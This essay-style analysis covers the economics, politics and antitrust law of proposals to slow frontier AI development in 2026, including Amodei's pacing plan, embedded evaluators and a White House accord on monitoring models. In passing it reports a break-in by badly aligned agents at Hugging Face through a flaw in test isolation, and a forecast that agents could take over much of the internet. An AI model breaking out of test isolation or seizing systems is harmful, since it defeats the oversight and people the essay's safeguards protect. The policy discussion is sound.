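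Its rival expects this and produces less, which gives each firm a reason to borrow. When both borrow, they produce more and earn less than they would have without debt. This result depends on extra output being most valuable in good times. If it were most valuable in bad times, debt would make firms compete less aggressively.

The same reasoning can apply to a hurried release. Suppose a developer will be worth $120 billion if it waits. If it hurries, it has an even chance of being worth $200 billion or nothing, an average of $100 billion. With no debt, its shareholders prefer to wait. If the company owes $100 billion, waiting leaves them $20 billion, while hurrying leaves them $100 billion half the time, an average of $50 billion. They now prefer to hurry, and the lenders bear most of the loss if the gamble fails.

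OpenAI had no debt in March 2026, but its compute commitments could have a similar effect to debt. If OpenAI failed, its suppliers would be left with contracts it could not pay, and its shareholders would not have to make up the difference. The effect is strong only when failure is a real possibility. Anthropic has so much cash that its shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss from a bad gamble. The theory fits OpenAI better, and would fit it even better if investors stopped funding its losses.

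Suppliers that also own shares, such as Amazon, have less reason to welcome such a gamble than investors who only hold shares. Brander and Lewis's theory is therefore a better guide to what developers might do in a financial crisis than to what they did in 2026.

### Few competitors, with a lot to lose

Capital intensity might make a slowdown easier to arrange, because few companies can afford to take part in the race, and a handful of chief executives can negotiate in a way that hundreds could not. In ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei listed the big companies able to train frontier models as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI, with DeepSeek possibly joining them. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September 2026 two American companies dominated the frontier.

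Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site that uses a gigawatt of power needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and a building that satellites can photograph. Governments could therefore keep track of who has enough chips to train a frontier model.

An inspector who can see a data center only from outside still can't tell what its chips are doing. If OpenAI had used all its capacity at the end of 2025 for a training run the size of Grok 4's, it could have finished within a week, and the inspector could not have told the run apart from heavy use of ChatGPT. Enforcing a limit on training or research therefore requires access to the company's internal records.

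The number of competitors might not stay small through a long slowdown either. Followers can reproduce much of what the leaders do within about a year, at lower cost. If only two or three companies slowed down, they would soon need to bring others into the agreement.

The high spending that limits frontier development to a few companies also gives them more to lose by slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" for creating the conditions for the worst outcomes. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the same tension, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand while their leaders endorsed a slower pace. Chipmakers, cloud companies and their lenders have also invested on the assumption that the race will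 continue, and any of them might lobby against a limit.

Capital probably helps more with short, shared delays than with long ones. A few rich companies can easily agree on an extra month of testing and pay for it from their cash reserves. A year-long limit would threaten the growth their investors and suppliers are counting on.

### The letter and the September essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories noted that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and called for the ability to slow frontier development if necessary.

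The letter is not binding, and employees cannot commit their companies to a delay or cancel a compute contract. They do have influence, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave. The letter gives a chief executive who decides to slow down some reason to think many staff will support the decision, even if it reduces the value of their shares.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set out a more detailed plan. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about the speed of progress because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He thought a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and outside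 evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training and technical progress would continue.

He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
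3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The idea comes partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Embedded evaluators address the problem of a team cheating on an agreement, because a developer is more likely to keep a promise if it can see that its rivals are keeping theirs.

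Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds this promise credible because it requires Anthropic to give up money, confidentiality and some of its managers' freedom. The Italian newspaper points out that the other two steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so they are more demands than commitments.

Embedded evaluators add little to a developer's bills. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the compute payments Anthropic owed for the year to September 2027. Evaluators also delay a model only if they find something that persuades the company to stop.

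Limits on progress would cost much more. Amodei argues that developers could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is plausible for their positions relative to each other. But the three steps would not change their contracts with suppliers. If a limit delayed every developer's next model by six months, none would lose customers to another, but all would have to pay for compute without the revenue they expected from the new models. Developers with little cash would find that harder than Google or Anthropic.

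### How rivals and governments replied

Sam Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators, but did not commit the company to any particular limit.

Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would cost its developer sales and give only limited protection, because the developer's own staff and agents could still use it internally. Rivals could also keep improving their models in private, so each would still fear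 falling behind.

According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a version of the plan. The governments whose help Amodei wanted were less encouraging. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

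### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

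The one-page document describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

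The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

Nothing in the accord slows development. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Companies can comply without delaying a model or leaving a chip idle, which may explain why six rivals signed on the same day. Outside auditors could still be useful later, because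 a government that wanted to limit progress would need people inside the companies who already knew how to check compliance.

### What developers have done since

Anthropic has partly kept its promise. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. In his essay on Amodei's follow-up, Mowshowitz praises both OpenAI and Anthropic for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them everything an employee would have. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and they have found full access expensive and inconvenient.

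Developers have not agreed on any joint limit. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some development since September and invested more in safety, while continuing to release frontier models. The companies describe this as moderating their pace. The United States and China have announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It helps governments respond to accidents but does not limit anyone's progress.

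On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary steps to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his five principles:

- Developers assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
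- Developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before they use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- Developers meet set safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

A developer could cover its fixed costs more easily under the waiting period than under the other limits. During those 60 to 90 days, it could still sell the new model and use its chips to serve customers. It would lose some research progress but keep the revenue it needs to pay its suppliers, whereas under a general delay to releases it would lose both.

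The proposed period is also longer than a typical lead at the frontier, which lasts about seven weeks. A company that adopted it alone could expect a rival to overtake it before it was allowed to use its best model. Anthropic's own voluntary version lasts only 14 days, less than a third of a typical lead. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a period Amodei thinks Anthropic could accept if the law bound its rivals too.

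The law does not yet exist. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto a bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei, and have proposed a permanent ban on AI systems too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would leave developers with data centres they had built partly to train those systems.

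### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

An agreement to slow down is also an agreement among competitors to offer customers less than they could. The main American law against such agreements is the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that lose a private lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

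Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a plan to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm finds that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, reduces the legal risk for companies that do research together, but it was not designed for companies that agree to do less research.

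A good motive might not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and left that judgement to Congress. Developers who agreed to limit the speed of development would be making a similar argument, although they could try to show that the limit also improved their products.

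Developers have several legally safer options. Each can slow down alone and hope that others follow, because competitors may legally copy each other's public policies as long as they do not agree to. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law or share safety research. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) recommended joint research of this kind and more outside oversight of developers. Competition law is less of an obstacle to such research and oversight because neither stops anyone from selling a product.

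Their paper also lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate:

- They trust one another to do the same.
- They all gain if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by breaking its word.
- They all suffer if nobody cooperates.

Embedded evaluators help with trust, and the incidents of 2026 made the shared dangers more obvious. Fixed compute bills make the third condition harder to meet.

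According to Miller, Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. The accord does not provide one, since a voluntary document cannot suspend the Sherman Act, even one the president has signed. At their regular meetings, the signatories can probably discuss how to monitor a model, but discussing when to release one would carry a much greater legal risk.

Critics of pacing think legal suspicion of it is justified. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company can benefit from a costly rule if the government makes its rivals follow it too. The American Conservative similarly warns that strict rules would crush start-ups and protect established companies. It also questions METR's independence because, it says, METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at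 Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic does have something to gain, because a $200 million annual bill for evaluators is small for Anthropic and could ruin a new company. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But a law could apply only to companies that spend above a threshold, which would spare start-ups until they were close to the frontier. A limit on using new models for research would also hurt the leader most, because it has the best model. The cartel objection is stronger against private talks among the leading companies than against a public law that legislators can write themselves.

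### The case against slowing down

Trump's main argument is that American limits would not bind Chinese developers, so the United States could lose its lead over China if it slowed down. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If American developers worked at half speed for six months, they would make three months' progress while their Chinese rivals made six, and the American lead would shrink from nine months to six. A longer slowdown could eliminate the lead.

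Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he agrees that an authoritarian state must not win the race. He wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, guarding models against theft and preventing rivals from copying models by training on their answers. These measures would make an American slowdown safer, but they also make a global agreement harder to reach. The Global Times cited "technological barriers" as evidence that the plan was meant to hold China back. Chinese leaders have little reason to join a slowdown if they think its purpose is to keep them behind.

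Other opponents worry about delayed benefits. Amodei shares this concern. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a future system would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate well how many lives a delay would lose or how much it would reduce the risk, so people who agree on the reasoning can still disagree about whether to slow down.

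The benefits lost in a slowdown also depend on what it stops. Researchers could keep using existing models to look for new drugs during a pause in training, and Amodei's waiting period would not take new models away from them. They would lose only what a later, more capable model could have added.

Some critics doubt that the danger is large enough to justify these proposals. Il Foglio complains that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his forecast of a takeover of the internet within a year. It prefers better isolation for tests, tighter limits on what agents can access, fast reporting of incidents, and liability for companies whose negligence causes damage. These measures would cost developers far less than a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already adopted some of them. They deal well with failures like the one at Hugging Face, where a test's isolation had a flaw, but they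 would help less with a model that could find flaws its developers did not know about.

Opponents and supporters of pacing also expect different futures. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that many critics of the July letter want AI to go fast, but the pace they imagine is much slower than the one he expects. Someone who thinks AI will spread through the economy over decades sees little use in an extra year for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are finally good enough to study.
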